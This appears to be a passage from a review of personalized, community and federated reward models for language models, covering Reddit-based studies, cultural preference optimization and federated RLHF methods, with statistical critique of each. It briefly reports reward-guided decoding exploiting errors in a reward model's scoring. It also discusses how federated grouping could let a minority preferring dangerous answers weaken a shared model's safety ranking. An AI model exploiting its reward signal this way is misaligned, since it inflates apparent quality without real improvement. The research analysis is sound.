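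Inferring the list of criteria from a person's past is harder. When Ma and colleagues added up to ten of the user's earlier questions to the prompt, the general-purpose reward models became less accurate. Accuracy recovered, and often exceeded the original level, when a separate model first turned the questions into likely criteria. These histories contain no choices, so there are no labels to swap. A model that does well with them has learned to infer a person's needs from their interests, which is useful but differs from learning their taste.

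### From ranking responses to writing them

A reward model that ranks responses correctly may still be a poor guide for a language model that has to write them. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, studied this with reward-guided decoding, which avoids the cost of training a separate language model for each user. At each step, the language model proposes several possible next tokens (words or parts of words), and the program picks the one with the highest value of

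$$\log \pi + \lambda r$$

where π is the probability that the language model gives the token, r is the reward model's score and λ sets how much the reward counts.

On TL;DR, they measured how often each reward model, alone and in the combined formula, ranked the preferred summary first. They ordered the methods by each measure and compared the two orders using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. It was between 0.08 and 0.31, depending on the size of the language model. One method that gives each user a small separate network ranked 77% of pairs correctly on its own. With this method, the combined formula ranked only 50% to 55% correctly, less than the language models did without any reward model.

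To test the writing itself, Rezk and colleagues built a dataset of researchers' abstracts and the titles they gave their papers. The rejected title in each pair belongs to another paper on a similar subject, so a reward model can often pick the right title by checking which one fits the abstract. This may be why a pooled model reached 85% accuracy. LoRe, the weighted-sum method, reached 66%.

Despite this difference of 19 points, the two reward models led to equally good titles as measured by ROUGE-1, which counts the words that a generated title shares with the real one. With a 7-billion-parameter language model, titles guided by either reward model scored 46.0, compared with 45.5 for unguided titles. The pooled reward model, however, scored the titles it had guided higher than the unguided ones 99.9% of the time, which suggests that the guidance exploited errors in its scoring.

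Rezk and colleagues got better results without the reward model. They put eight of a researcher's past examples in the language model's prompt, choosing those most relevant to the new abstract, and the ROUGE-1 score rose to 48.9. Only models with at least 3 billion parameters showed this advantage. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the examples led to worse titles than no examples, which is another reason to expect larger models to do better on Wang and colleagues' reversal test. Some of the gain may come from vocabulary, since researchers tend to reuse the terms of their field, but Rezk and colleagues did not test this by swapping the labels.

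Their results may also be specific to reward-guided decoding, in which reward models score unfinished text. But Ma and colleagues found only a loose connection between benchmark accuracy and response quality when the reward model was used to pick the best of 16 responses or to train the language model. Across six general-purpose reward models, the rank correlation was 0.26 for picking and 0.37 for training. The reward model with the lowest accuracy produced the second-best responses both times. An auditor who wants to know how a personalized assistant will behave therefore has to test both what it writes and how its reward model ranks responses.

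## Reward models for single communities

A busy online forum collects thousands of votes a day, so a community reward model has far more training data than a personal one. It might also learn collective tacit knowledge. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared community models with pooled ones on 15 Reddit communities, and also tested chatbots given only a description of each community.

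### How votes become a measure of approval

VASTU contains 75,000 comments from 2016 and early 2017, with 5,000 from each community. The communities discuss games, science, politics and personal advice, or answer members' questions. The researchers ranked each community's comments by score (upvotes minus downvotes). They counted comments above the 95th percentile as valued and those below the 70th as not valued, and took equal numbers of each. (An appendix describes the lower group as the bottom 30% instead.) They left out comments between the two cutoffs, so the models only had to separate clear successes from the rest.

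Votes are an imperfect signal of what a community values. More people see a comment that appears early or near the top of a thread, and voters tend to follow earlier votes. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge these biases but do not correct for them. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's AI search tool, points out that writing style also affects votes. Scores also hide disagreement, since a comment with 20 upvotes and no downvotes has the same score as one with 520 upvotes and 500 downvotes.

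People also upvote things that are false. In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) trained one reward model on votes from about 14,000 Reddit communities and used it to train six language models on ordinary chat data. All six became slightly better at recognizing humour but did worse on a test of common misconceptions.

### Description, pooled training and separate models

Goyal and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, another name for the AUC used in CreativePreferences, on which guessing earns 0.5.

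The easiest way to give a model local knowledge is to describe the community in the prompt. GPT-4o scored 0.58 when given only the comment, 0.61 with the community's name and description added, and 0.62 when the prompt also included the parent comment. Adding three labelled examples from the community to the comment-only prompt raised the score to 0.60. GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse throughout, and GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, never scored above 0.57.

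The alternative is to train on votes, with either one model for all 15 communities or one for each. Logistic regression and XGBoost use measured features of a comment, such as politeness and readability, and a numerical summary of its meaning. BERT and ModernBERT are small language models that also take the text as input.

| Model | One for all communities | One per community |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.65 | 0.69 |
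| XGBoost | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| BERT | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| ModernBERT | 0.73 | 0.74 |

Training a separate model for each community helps logistic regression most, probably because that method gives each feature one fixed weight. A pooled version has to give supportive language the same weight in an advice forum as in a gaming forum. XGBoost combines decision trees, so the effect of one feature can depend on others, and the language models can respond to topic and vocabulary directly. Their pooled versions can already treat communities differently, so separate training adds little.

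Goyal and colleagues conclude that local models consistently outperform global ones and that platforms should move towards decentralized designs. The local models are ahead in every comparison, but for the best model the difference is 0.01, while results across the 15 local models have a standard deviation of 0.04. The paper also compares a single figure for each pooled model with an average of 15 local figures, and the averaging itself could produce a gap this small.

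Training on votes instead of relying on a description makes a bigger difference, with the pooled ModernBERT scoring 0.11 higher than GPT-4o's best result. Part of this gap comes from the measure, because GPT-4o answered only "high" or "low", so many pairs of comments tied, and a tie counts as half right. Assuming ModernBERT's scores follow a normal distribution, limiting it to the same two answers would lower its 0.73 to about 0.67. The prompt also asked whether a comment would be in the top 5%, although half the comments in the test were. This may partly explain why chatbots with the plainest prompts missed more than 80% of the valued comments.

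A comparison with DialogRPT, an older model trained on votes from across Reddit, avoids these problems and supports the same conclusion. DialogRPT gives graded scores and reached only 0.59. Training on the judgments of the communities in question therefore matters much more than keeping a separate model for each.

This doesn't mean the communities are interchangeable. The local models did at least as well as the pooled one, although each was trained on about 4,000 comments and the pooled model on about 60,000. Either comments from the community being modelled are more useful than comments from elsewhere, or the extra data had stopped helping. A pooled model with a small adapter for each community might benefit from both the larger dataset and the community-specific comments. Goyal and colleagues recommend this design but leave testing it to future work.

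### Would newer chatbots do better?

Prompting may be able to exceed 0.62, because the three chatbots are now old and Goyal and colleagues put at most three examples in a prompt. A prompt for a current model could include hundreds of a community's past votes.

The nearest evidence on newer models comes from a different task. Wen, Lim and Ma (2026), in *Handle with CARE*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to write the comment that a Reddit community would post under a news article about COVID-19. They compared its tone with that of the most upvoted real comments in 207 communities. Telling Gemini 3.1 Pro which community it was writing for improved the match in 95 communities and worsened it in 75. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the match improved in 79 and worsened in 85. Adding both the community's description of itself and step-by-step reasoning worsened the match in more communities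 than it improved, for both models.

The name helped both models reproduce how negative or varied each community's comments were overall, but they were much less successful at predicting a community's reaction to a particular article. A reward model needs this second ability because it has to judge one response at a time. But neither model was given any of the communities' votes, so the study does not show how well a new model would do with them.

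### Norms that differ between communities

Goyal and colleagues also tested whether a low toxicity score predicts approval. It did worse than chance (AUROC 0.45), so when a valued comment was paired with a less valued one, the valued comment was slightly more likely to be the more toxic. The researchers had already dropped every comment that moderators removed, which probably took out the worst abuse. The remaining comments include swearing and rough jokes that these forums accept, some of which a safety filter based on a central standard would mark down.

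The researchers measured how far each feature moved XGBoost's predictions in different communities. Supportive and polite language was the strongest sign of a valued comment in the advice communities, but it counted slightly against a comment in gaming, science and politics. Writing in the first person helped in advice forums, where members share their experience, but hurt in science. Questions helped in science but hurt in advice and politics. XGBoost's AUROC is only 0.67, so these patterns describe a small part of what voters respond to.

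Other values are common to most of Reddit, which helps explain why pooled models do so well. *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values* (2024) extracted values from highly upvoted comments in 80 communities. Humour, relatability and brevity appeared throughout, while historical context and gameplay mattered only in some communities.

None of these norms is hard to put into words once someone has found it, but the official descriptions leave a lot out. *The Language of Approval* (2025) examined posts from 100 communities and found a persistent gap between the written rules and what earns approval. Goyal and colleagues read 150 of GPT-4o's mistakes and found that it often rejected short or profane comments and inside jokes, which a fuller description could have covered. VASTU therefore shows that votes contain knowledge missing from a community's description, but it doesn't show that this knowledge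 is tacit, because the researchers never gave a chatbot a fuller description.

### Learning from what a community lets stand

Many communities have no usable votes, and asking members to label responses can be intrusive, for example in a support group for people with eating disorders. In *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, Gerard and Volkova (2026) try to learn preferences from the posts themselves. They assume that a community ignores or removes what it dislikes, so the responses that remain should cluster around its norms.

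Their method turns each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, which makes it a point in space. To score a new response x, the program finds the 150 past prompts most similar to the current one and collects the responses they received. It then measures how crowded the space around x is:

$$\text{density}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-\lVert x-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}$$

Here $x_j$ is a past response, n is the number of past responses and σ sets how quickly a response's influence fades with distance. If σ = 1 and there are two past responses, a candidate at distances 0.5 and 1 from them has a density of about 0.74, and one at distances 2 and 3 has a density of about 0.07. The program labels the candidate with the higher density as chosen and the other as rejected, then trains the language model on such pairs with DPO.

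Gerard and Volkova checked the density scores against real votes in seven Reddit communities. The table gives the share of pairs in which each method picked the response with more support.

| Community | Density, all prompts | Density, similar prompts | Reward model trained on votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AskHR | 68% | 71% | 75% |
| AskBaking | 53% | 60% | 65% |
| AskCulinary | 51% | 57% | 72% |
| AskHistorians | 60% | 72% | 74% |
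| ChangeMyView | 57% | 61% | 68% |
| AskSocialScience | 59% | 64% | 80% |
| AskScienceFiction | 49% | 65% | 72% |

Using only similar prompts helped in all seven communities, so what counts as a good response depends on the question as well as the community. But a single reward model trained on votes beat the density scores in every community, by an average of eight points. As in VASTU, having people's judgments mattered more than having a separate model.

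The posts in this test included both the more popular and the less popular response from each pair. Density therefore measures how typical a response is, and typical responses happen to be somewhat more popular. It can also rank responses badly when none of them resembles an earlier post. In a discussion of whether compounded semaglutide, a weight-loss drug, was safe, the program ranked a remark about the keto diet above one about the drug.

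Gerard and Volkova then trained models for eating disorder communities on Reddit, Twitter and specialist forums, and for Russian-language groups that document a conflict. Three language models judged which outputs were more relevant and sounded more like the community. The judges preferred density-trained models to models trained only to imitate the same posts in 54% to 58% of comparisons. (For the Reddit group, the paper's text gives 58.8% and its table 53.8%.) On a sample of 200 examples, the judges agreed with the majority of human experts 78% of the time.

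Nobody measured whether the responses would help or harm a reader. In an eating disorder community, a response can sound authentic because it repeats advice that makes people sicker. Gerard and Volkova acknowledge that their method reproduces harmful norms along with good ones, and that the harmful ones have to be corrected by other means, such as filtering the data. They advise against using the method across a whole platform and think that communities with harmful norms still need explicit human supervision.

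### Countries as communities

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) presents SCPO, a method that keeps a pooled model as a reference point. SCPO uses PRISM's ratings of chatbot responses to build a reward model for each of seven countries (Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada).

SCPO begins by scoring every preference pair with the pooled model. It discards pairs on which the pooled model and the country's annotator clearly agree, since there is little to learn from them. Each remaining pair gets a weight of

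$$W = \min\left(e^{(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))/\beta},\ 1\right)$$

where r is the pooled model's score and β controls how steeply the weight falls. At β = 1, a pair counts for 0.82 if the pooled model scores the annotator's choice 0.2 lower than the other response, and for 0.14 if it scores it 2 lower. The country's model therefore learns mostly from mild disagreements. Oh and colleagues reason that a strong disagreement is more likely to be a mistake or an extreme view.

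The headline gain of up to seven points over ordinary training on a country's data comes from Mexico, where accuracy rose from 60.9% to 67.7%. The average over seven countries rose from 62.1% to 62.7%, or to 63.4% after tuning. With Tülu 3, a larger pooled model, the best version averaged 63.0%, compared with 62.9% for ordinary training and 62.6% for the pooled model without local training, and Mexico stayed below 54%. Some of these countries have little more than 20 people in PRISM, and only 15% of those people were in the test set, so a country's result can depend on three or four people.

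Oh and colleagues also tested the models on just the pairs where a country's annotators disagreed with the pooled model. The best version with the smaller pooled model agreed with the annotators on 29% of these pairs, so a country's reward model misses most of what makes the country's choices distinctive. Compared with the pooled model, this version gained about 12 points of overall accuracy by correcting such pairs and lost about seven on pairs the pooled model had judged correctly. Training only on disagreements, without the weights, raised the 29% to 63%, but overall accuracy fell to 47%, worse than guessing.

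The researchers regard a high score on the disagreements as a possible sign of bias, which is reasonable in some cases. One of the strongest disagreements involved a response that ended in stray computer code. But another pair with a low weight came from a South African who had asked whether rich people control the government. This person preferred a response that called the topic complex to one that said some wealthy people have significant influence. The formula cannot distinguish a considered political judgment from a slip, and it favors the pooled model's ranking in both cases.

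This reference point is useful for oversight because it produces a list of every pair on which local people and the pooled model differ. An auditor could read the list and decide which differences to allow, whereas SCPO uses a formula to decide.

### Who counts as the community

A community reward model still pools its members' preferences, so it fails members who disagree with the majority. It may even serve them worse than a platform-wide model would. Suppose that 30% of a history forum's members enjoy jokes, compared with 60% of people across the platform. A platform-wide model would rank a joke first, which suits those members, but the forum's own model would rank it last.

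The problem is as hard for countries as for forums. Oh and colleagues warn that national averages can hide the views of minorities within a country. Their data are also in English, even for Chile, Mexico and Israel, which leaves out people who would rather use Spanish or Hebrew.

Some members have no influence on the reward model. Votes leave out people who read without voting, and VASTU also excludes removed comments and everything by banned users. Gerard and Volkova point out that people who have left are missing too. If members leave because they disagree with the majority, the remaining votes become more uniform, and the next model will learn from a consensus that the departures helped create. Density scores further disadvantage dissenters, because an unusual response gets a low score even if members respect it. The method was also less accurate where voters were more divided.

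Moderators and voters may value different comments. *Mind Your Ps and Qs* (2025) describes a tool that uses a separate model for each Reddit community to show moderators comments they might want to encourage. The models predict votes, but a community can replace its model with one trained on moderators' decisions. That would transfer authority from the voters to a few moderators without changing where the data is stored.

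One alternative is to predict how opinion divides instead of giving a single score. Lin and Wei (2026), in *CommunityBench*, tested this with 12,149 questions from 6,919 Reddit communities. They gave 17 language models a profile of each community and set four tasks:

- choose the response that the community prefers
- estimate how support divides among the responses
- write a response in the community's style
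- identify a community from its preferences

The best model chose the preferred response 40% of the time, from an average of four options. Estimating how support was divided was harder, with a rank correlation of at most 0.17 between estimated and actual support, where 0 means no relationship. Models also did worse on small communities, which have the least data to train their own reward model even though they would benefit most from one.

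Lin and Wei had to estimate the actual split between upvotes and downvotes on each comment, because Reddit publishes only a comment's net score. They inferred the split using the share of upvotes on the whole post. The benchmark averages fewer than two questions per community, so it can compare language models but cannot show whether any particular community's minority is treated fairly.

People also belong to several groups at once, so one group's norms are a poor guide to what a member thinks. Lin and Wei had a language model answer survey questions as a person described by a single attribute, such as religion or social status, and then by a full profile. The full-profile answers were usually more accurate, and the single-attribute answers matched them less than half the time.

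An auditor would need to know who cast each vote to find out whether a community reward model keeps failing the same people. Public Reddit data contain only vote totals, so nobody outside Reddit can run this check on the models in VASTU. PRISM identifies its annotators by number, so Oh and colleagues could have reported accuracy for each person, but they give only national averages.

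## Federated reward models and what averaging preserves

The reward models described so far all learned from choices collected in one place. In federated learning, clients train on their own choices without sharing them, and the server usually averages the weights they return. If one client wants more jokes and another wants fewer, the average of their models favours neither. Experiments from 2026 show that the average can still contain something useful to both, under conditions that real preference data may not meet.

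### FedBis and FedBiscuit

*Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presented the first designs for RLHF with federated clients. In its scenario, people ask a language model private questions on their phones. The phone shows two responses, the person picks one, and the resulting preference pair never leaves the phone.

In the simpler design, FedBis, each client trains a binary selector instead of an ordinary reward model. The selector takes a prompt and both responses as input and outputs "A" or "B", which needs less computation than scoring the responses separately. Each pair appears in both orders during training so that the selector doesn't learn to favour whichever response comes first. Training uses FedAvg, with a few randomly chosen clients in each round and 30 steps per client.

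After 500 rounds, the server uses the selector as a stand-in for the clients. A language model writes several responses to each of the server's own prompts, and the selector picks the better response from each pair. The server then trains the language model on these artificial preference pairs with DPO.

FedBiscuit uses three or five selectors. Every 50 or 100 rounds, the server sends all of them to every client, and each client reports how well each selector predicts its held-out choices. The server groups clients by their best selector, then moves clients out of the largest groups until all groups are about the same size. The selectors label the server's pairs by majority vote. Wu and colleagues expect voting to make it harder for the language model to exploit one selector's errors.

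They tested both designs on TL;DR, with 53 of its annotators as clients. An AI judge compared the resulting summaries with human-written ones. The table shows how often the judge preferred the summaries from each of two language models when the selector was Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model.

| Training | Gemma-2B | LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 67% | 77% |
| FedDPO (clients train the language model directly) | 49% | 77% |
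| FedBis, one selector | 87% | 90% |
| FedBiscuit, three selectors | 78% | 83% |
| FedBiscuit, five selectors | 74% | 82% |

One selector did slightly better than several here when the selector was LLaMA-2, but worse when it was Gemma. Wu and colleagues explain that TL;DR's annotators held meetings to reach a consensus, so there was little disagreement for groups to capture. They also ran a question-answering test with 200 clients, but each client was a mixture of Reddit topics rather than a person. With Gemma, the best win rates against GPT-4 were 4.6% for FedBis and 4.1% for FedBiscuit. With LLaMA-2, they were 5.3% and 5.6%. The margins of error were around 0.3 points, so the two methods are hard to distinguish.

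None of these results shows whether the clients got what they wanted, because the judges rated general quality and the researchers did not report how well a selector predicted any particular client's choices. The experiments show that a server can obtain a useful preference signal without seeing the data, but not that the signal contains local knowledge.

### Local data, one outcome

Both designs keep the data local and give everyone the same language model. The labelling step removes evidence of disagreement that a pooled reward model would keep. Suppose the selector estimates a 70% probability that a client prefers response A. The server labels A as the chosen response and does the same for every similar pair, so the language model trains on data in which the choice looks unanimous. Voting has the same effect: if three selectors represent three equal groups and only one group prefers B,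 A wins every vote by two to one.

Active clients can also have far more influence than others. The 53 annotators supplied between 1 and 12,985 pairs each. If the server weights clients by their number of pairs, as FedAvg does, the most active annotator has about 14% of the total weight and the least active has almost none.

An auditor can at least read all the pairs that train the final language model, because the prompts and responses belong to the server. Finding the source of a bad label is harder. Wu and colleagues suggest secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique that reveals only the combined update to the server, so that it cannot infer a client's preferences from that client's weights. This also prevents an auditor from tracing a fault to a client.

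Fan, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *FedRLHF*, moved more of the process onto the client. Each client keeps its own reward function and uses it to train a local copy of the model that acts or writes. The server averages these copies. For client k, the reward for taking action a in situation s is

$$R_k(s,a) = R_k^0(s,a) + \lambda H_k(s,a)$$

where $R_k^0$ is a basic reward for the task, $H_k$ is that person's feedback and λ sets how much the feedback counts. A client's copy can therefore adapt to its own feedback during a round, but the next round begins by replacing it with the average. Clients would have to save a separate copy to keep their adaptations.

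Fan and colleagues prove a lower bound on the shared model's performance on the basic task. The bound weakens as the clients' models move further from the shared one, which they describe as a trade-off between personalization and performance. However, a weaker bound only guarantees less about the shared model's performance. It doesn't show that personalization must make that performance worse.

The experiments involved little real conflict between clients. In one, a program generated feedback for ten clients from real users' film ratings. Accuracy at predicting high ratings rose from 63% to 78% over five rounds. The correlation between predicted and actual rankings still ranged from 0.06 for one user to 0.61 for another, so the shared training served some people much better than others. In another experiment, five clients trained GPT-2 to write film reviews. They differed only in how much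 weight they gave to sentiment relative to fluency, so no two had opposite preferences.

A server can combine scores instead of model weights. In *APPA* (2026), each group scores the language model's responses with its own preference predictor, and the server merges the scores into one reward. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) studies a rule that gives more weight to groups that earlier versions of the model served badly. Sharing scores is better for oversight in one respect, because the server can see which group objects to which response. But the process still produces only one language model, and *Federated Agent Optimization* (2026) warns that a single global evaluator may be wrong for every client.

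### A shared model at chance accuracy

FedBiscuit assumes that clients with conflicting preferences need separate models. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, tested this assumption for personal reward models. In their setup, each client starts from a copy of the server's model, trains it further on its own pairs and keeps the result. This local training can change every parameter in the adapter, so a client isn't limited to weighting a few fixed components.

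The experiment had 40 simulated clients. GPT-4o-mini wrote two responses to each of 52,000 prompts. For half of the prompts, one response was at an elementary level and the other at PhD level. For the rest, one was humorous and the other was not. Each client preferred one level and either humorous or non-humorous responses, which made four groups of ten. The reward model was Qwen2-0.5B with an adapter. Training lasted 200 rounds, with five randomly chosen clients in each round and 30 local steps per client.

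The table compares three starting points before and after ten steps of local training.

| Starting point | Before | After ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| One model trained on everyone's pooled pairs | 50.45% | 52.15% |
| A separate model for each true group | 92.20% | 91.45% |
| One FedAvg model | 50.40% | 93.45% |

The FedAvg model began at chance and, within ten steps, overtook models built using the true groups, which a real server would not know. This lead is fragile. In a longer experiment with 400 rounds, it was only 0.3 points after ten steps, though it grew to 3.1 points after 80. The FedAvg model's lead over the pooled model is much larger, since both started with the same accuracy and only the FedAvg model improved quickly.

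Kim and colleagues explain the result by separating two things a reward model must learn: how to detect what distinguishes the responses, and which side the client prefers. A model for someone who dislikes jokes has to recognize them as reliably as a model for someone who enjoys them. All 40 clients therefore train the same kind of detector, which averaging reinforces, while their opposing preferences cancel out.

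### Two clients with opposite weights

A reward model with two adjustable numbers shows how this can happen. Let u be how strongly the model detects that one response is funnier than the other, and let v be how much humour adds to the score. The funny response's score minus the serious one's is then u × v, which should be positive for a client who likes jokes and negative for one who dislikes them.

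For the client who likes jokes, each training step adds (1 − p)u to v and (1 − p)v to u, where p is the probability the model assigns to the client's choice. Both changes have the opposite sign for the client who dislikes jokes. Suppose the server sends both clients a model with u = 0.5 and v = 0.

| | u after one step | v after one step | u after two steps | v after two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
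| Client who likes jokes | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Client who dislikes jokes | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.62 | −0.48 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0 | 0.62 | 0 |

If the server averages after one step, it gets back the model it started with. After two steps, both clients have strengthened their joke detectors. Averaging then keeps this improvement but cancels their opposing preferences, so the shared model still predicts 50% for every pair.

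Suppose many rounds have raised u to 2. The client who likes jokes takes one more step, which raises v from 0 to 1 and the gap to 2, so the model gives their choice a probability of 88%. The same step from the original model, with u = 0.5, would have produced a probability of only 53%. If the server averaged the two clients' scores instead of their weights, it would get zero for every pair and keep no detector.

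*FedAvg with Fine Tuning* (2022) proves a more general result for linear regression. When clients share an underlying representation of the data but need different predictions from it, FedAvg recovers the representation if they take at least two local steps per round, but not if they take one. *Global Federated Learning strategies for building efficient personalized models* (Kim, 2026), a doctoral dissertation, includes an earlier version of the experiment. FedAvg and pooled training gave similar results there with one local step, and FedAvg's advantage grew as the number of steps rose to 30. Kim and colleagues found that the advantage mostly disappeared when they made the steps ten times smaller, as one would expect if clients' models have to change by some amount before averaging helps.

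The actual FedAvg model cancelled preferences only partly. Its initial accuracy ranged from about 20% for one group to about 80% for another, so it still favoured some styles, but weakly enough for local training to reverse. On pairs that it ranked wrongly, it scored the wrong response higher by an average of 2.3 points, compared with 12.4 for the separate group models and 15.8 for the pooled model. Ten local steps corrected 92% of the FedAvg model's errors, but only 26% of the group models' errors and 21% of the pooled model's.

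Kim and colleagues also measured how much the gradient, which determines the direction and size of a training step, changed after one step. The average relative change was 0.10 for the FedAvg model and 1.14 for the pooled model. Successive steps add up when the gradient stays nearly the same, but they can partly undo one another when it changes by more than its own size.

The pooled model's large score gaps are puzzling, because contradictory preferences should have kept them small. The model may have memorized its training data. There were about 26,000 prompts for each scale, just enough to give each of 40 clients 650 pairs without reusing a prompt. If each prompt went to only one client, the pooled model was never trained on the same pair with opposite labels and could memorize the label for each pair. A better-tuned pooled model might be a stronger baseline.

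Like the other tests on simulated users, this one cannot reveal tacit knowledge. A client's own data are needed only to determine whether it prefers elementary or PhD-level responses and whether it likes humour. In the longer experiment, local training without the shared model reached only 58% after 80 steps, so nearly all of a personal model's ability came from other clients.

Averaging would be less helpful to someone who cares about a quality that the others ignore. In the two-number model, if one client in 40 trains the joke detector and the other 39 leave it unchanged, two local steps raise the average u by about 0.003 instead of 0.12. That client could still build the detector during the final local training, but with almost no help from the others. Averaging therefore preserves distinctions that many people make, even when they take opposite sides, but dilutes those that only a few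 people make, which are the strongest reason for having a local model.

### When one side is larger

The cancellation in the simulation depends on equal numbers of clients holding opposing preferences. Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with 30 clients who preferred elementary responses and ten who preferred PhD-level ones, while humour preferences stayed evenly split. FedAvg started at 61.80% and was still at 61.75% after ten local steps.

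In the two-number model, three clients who like jokes and one who dislikes them produce an average v of 0.24 after two steps, and further rounds can push it higher. Something similar seems to have happened in the experiment. On the pairs it got wrong, the FedAvg model scored the wrong option 27 points higher on average. Local training moved 97% of these pairs in the right direction but corrected only 2% within ten steps. Initial accuracy was about 98% for one majority group and close to 10% for one minority group.

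Random selection of clients adds to the problem. When 30 of 40 clients are on the same side, there is a 22% chance that all five clients in a round come from that side, and the other 10 clients then have no influence on that round's update.

To remove the imbalance, the researchers selected one client from each of the four groups in every round and a fifth client at random, leaving the rest of the training unchanged. Accuracy started at 54.95% and rose to 92.35% after ten steps.

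Kim's dissertation includes a test with groups of 5, 15, 15 and 5 clients, arranged so that 20 clients were on each side of both scales. A single FedAvg model still gave the best personal models. Unequal groups therefore need not be a problem if equal numbers of clients are on the opposing sides of each preference.

Longer training nearly removed the difference between ordinary and balanced selection. With the 30/10 split and ten local steps, ordinary FedAvg reached 90.55% after 400 rounds, up from 61.75% after 200. The balanced method's lead fell from about 31 points to less than two, and after 80 local steps it had no lead. Kim and colleagues conclude that imbalance slows training rather than preventing it.

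Cancellation alone doesn't explain this recovery, because the majority was still three times as large. Chance may have contributed, since the final model depends partly on which clients took part in the last few rounds, and the 400-round results come from a single run. Several runs of each length would show whether the failure after 200 rounds is typical.

### Finding groups in order to balance them

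In practice, the server has no record of which clients belong together, so Kim and colleagues' method, FedGD, groups them during the first half of training. The server starts several temporary models and assigns clients to them at random. Every 20 rounds, each client tests all the models on its own preference pairs and joins the one that best predicts its choices. The server then resets the models to a common starting point to remove what they learned from clients that have moved to another model.

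After the first half, the server fixes the groups, discards the temporary models and trains a new reward model from scratch. It selects clients evenly across groups and averages their weights in two stages:

$$\phi = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\;\sum_{c \in \text{group } k} \frac{N_c}{N_k}\,\phi_c$$

Here $\phi_c$ is the model returned by client c, $N_c$ is that client's number of pairs, $N_k$ is the total for the selected clients in group k, and K is the number of groups taking part in the round. Clients with more data get more weight within their group, but every group has the same weight. FedGD groups clients so that their conflicts cancel out, whereas FedBiscuit uses groups to keep conflicting clients apart.

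The groups don't have to be exactly right. With the 30/10 split, FedGD recovered all four groups when set to find four. When set to find two, it separated the clients by whether they preferred elementary or PhD-level responses, the only unbalanced preference. Accuracy after ten local steps was between 91.0% and 92.8% with two, three or four groups.

This balancing reduces privacy somewhat, since the server has to know each client's group. In the simulation, knowing a client's correct group reveals exactly which styles that client prefers. The temporary models expose more, because with five clients spread over four groups, a group often has just one client in a round, and secure aggregation would then have no other clients' weights to combine with that client's.

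FedGD also makes it hard to predict the final reward models from the shared one. A safety team can test the shared model, but ten local steps can turn it into models with opposite preferences, which stay with the clients. A shared model that adapts easily to harmless tastes might adapt just as easily to dangerous ones, but Kim and colleagues did not test this.

The failure with unequal groups suggests that the shared model gives some protection against clients who prefer dangerous answers. If nearly all clients prefer a refusal to a dangerous answer, their preferences will not cancel, and the shared model should score the refusal much higher. A few local steps might then fail to reverse the ranking, as they did for the minority in the experiment. But FedGD could weaken this protection. If ten of 40 clients preferred dangerous answers and formed one of two groups, they would influence the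 shared model as much as the other 30. The server cannot use the groups alone to distinguish a minority's taste from a harmful preference.

### Thirty-four real annotators

Kim and colleagues also tested FedGD on 34 TL;DR annotators, who supplied an average of about 4,250 pairs each. The table shows average accuracy before and after 240 local steps for three base models.

| Starting point | Qwen, 0.5 billion parameters | Qwen, 1.5 billion | Gemma, 2 billion |
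|---|---|---|---|
| No shared training | 51.24% → 54.59% | 49.59% → 61.12% | 58.53% → 67.71% |
| One model trained on pooled pairs | 58.06% → 61.00% | 63.71% → 64.53% | 64.65% → 66.41% |
| FedAvg | 60.82% → 63.00% | 67.88% → 68.53% | 71.29% → 71.47% |
| FedGD | 60.59% → 64.41% | 68.65% → 70.29% | 70.29% → 72.35% |

These results look very different from those of the simulation. With Gemma, the FedAvg model was 71.29% accurate before it had adapted to any annotator, so the annotators' preferences had mostly reinforced one another instead of cancelling out. It also predicted a typical annotator's choices better than a model trained only on that annotator's own choices, which reached 67.71%.

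FedAvg's lead over the pooled model is also hard to attribute to cancellation, because these annotators mostly agreed and the lead with Gemma was still 6.6 points before local training. As in the simulation, the pooled model may have had unsuitable training settings.

The differences that could reflect personal taste are much smaller. There were only 50 test pairs for each annotator. If a model is right 72% of the time, the standard error for one annotator is

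$$\sqrt{\frac{0.72 \times 0.28}{50}} \approx 0.063$$

or 6.3 percentage points. An annotator whose result is 78% and one whose result is 66% could easily have the same underlying accuracy. The results for FedGD had a standard deviation of 7.4 points across annotators, so most of the apparent variation between people could be sampling error.

Averaging over all 34 annotators uses 1,700 test pairs, which reduces the standard error to about 1.1 points. Local training improved the FedAvg model by 0.18 points, or three more correct answers out of 1,700. It gave FedGD 35 more correct answers, and FedGD finished 15 ahead of FedAvg.

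Both models in each comparison judged the same pairs, so the uncertainty depends on how often exactly one of them was right. If that happened on 170 pairs, a tenth of the total, chance would typically produce a difference of about 13 pairs (√170). FedGD's lead of 15 would then be unremarkable, while its improvement of 35 would probably be real. If it happened on a fifth of the pairs, the typical difference would be about 18, and the improvement would be less certain too. These calculations leave out variation between training runs, which could be just as large.

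### How much of the signal was personal

Even a real improvement during local training may not reflect personal preferences, because another 240 steps on Reddit summaries may teach a model more about good summaries in general. FedGD's reward model had more left to learn than FedAvg's, because it trained for half as many shared rounds and started one point lower with Gemma.

The results for different base models support this suspicion. Local training improved FedAvg by 2.2 points with the smallest model, 0.7 with the middle one and 0.2 with Gemma. Gains from general learning should shrink when the shared model is already good, whereas a more capable model should capture at least as much personal taste. FedGD's gains were less regular, at 3.8, 1.6 and 2.1 points.

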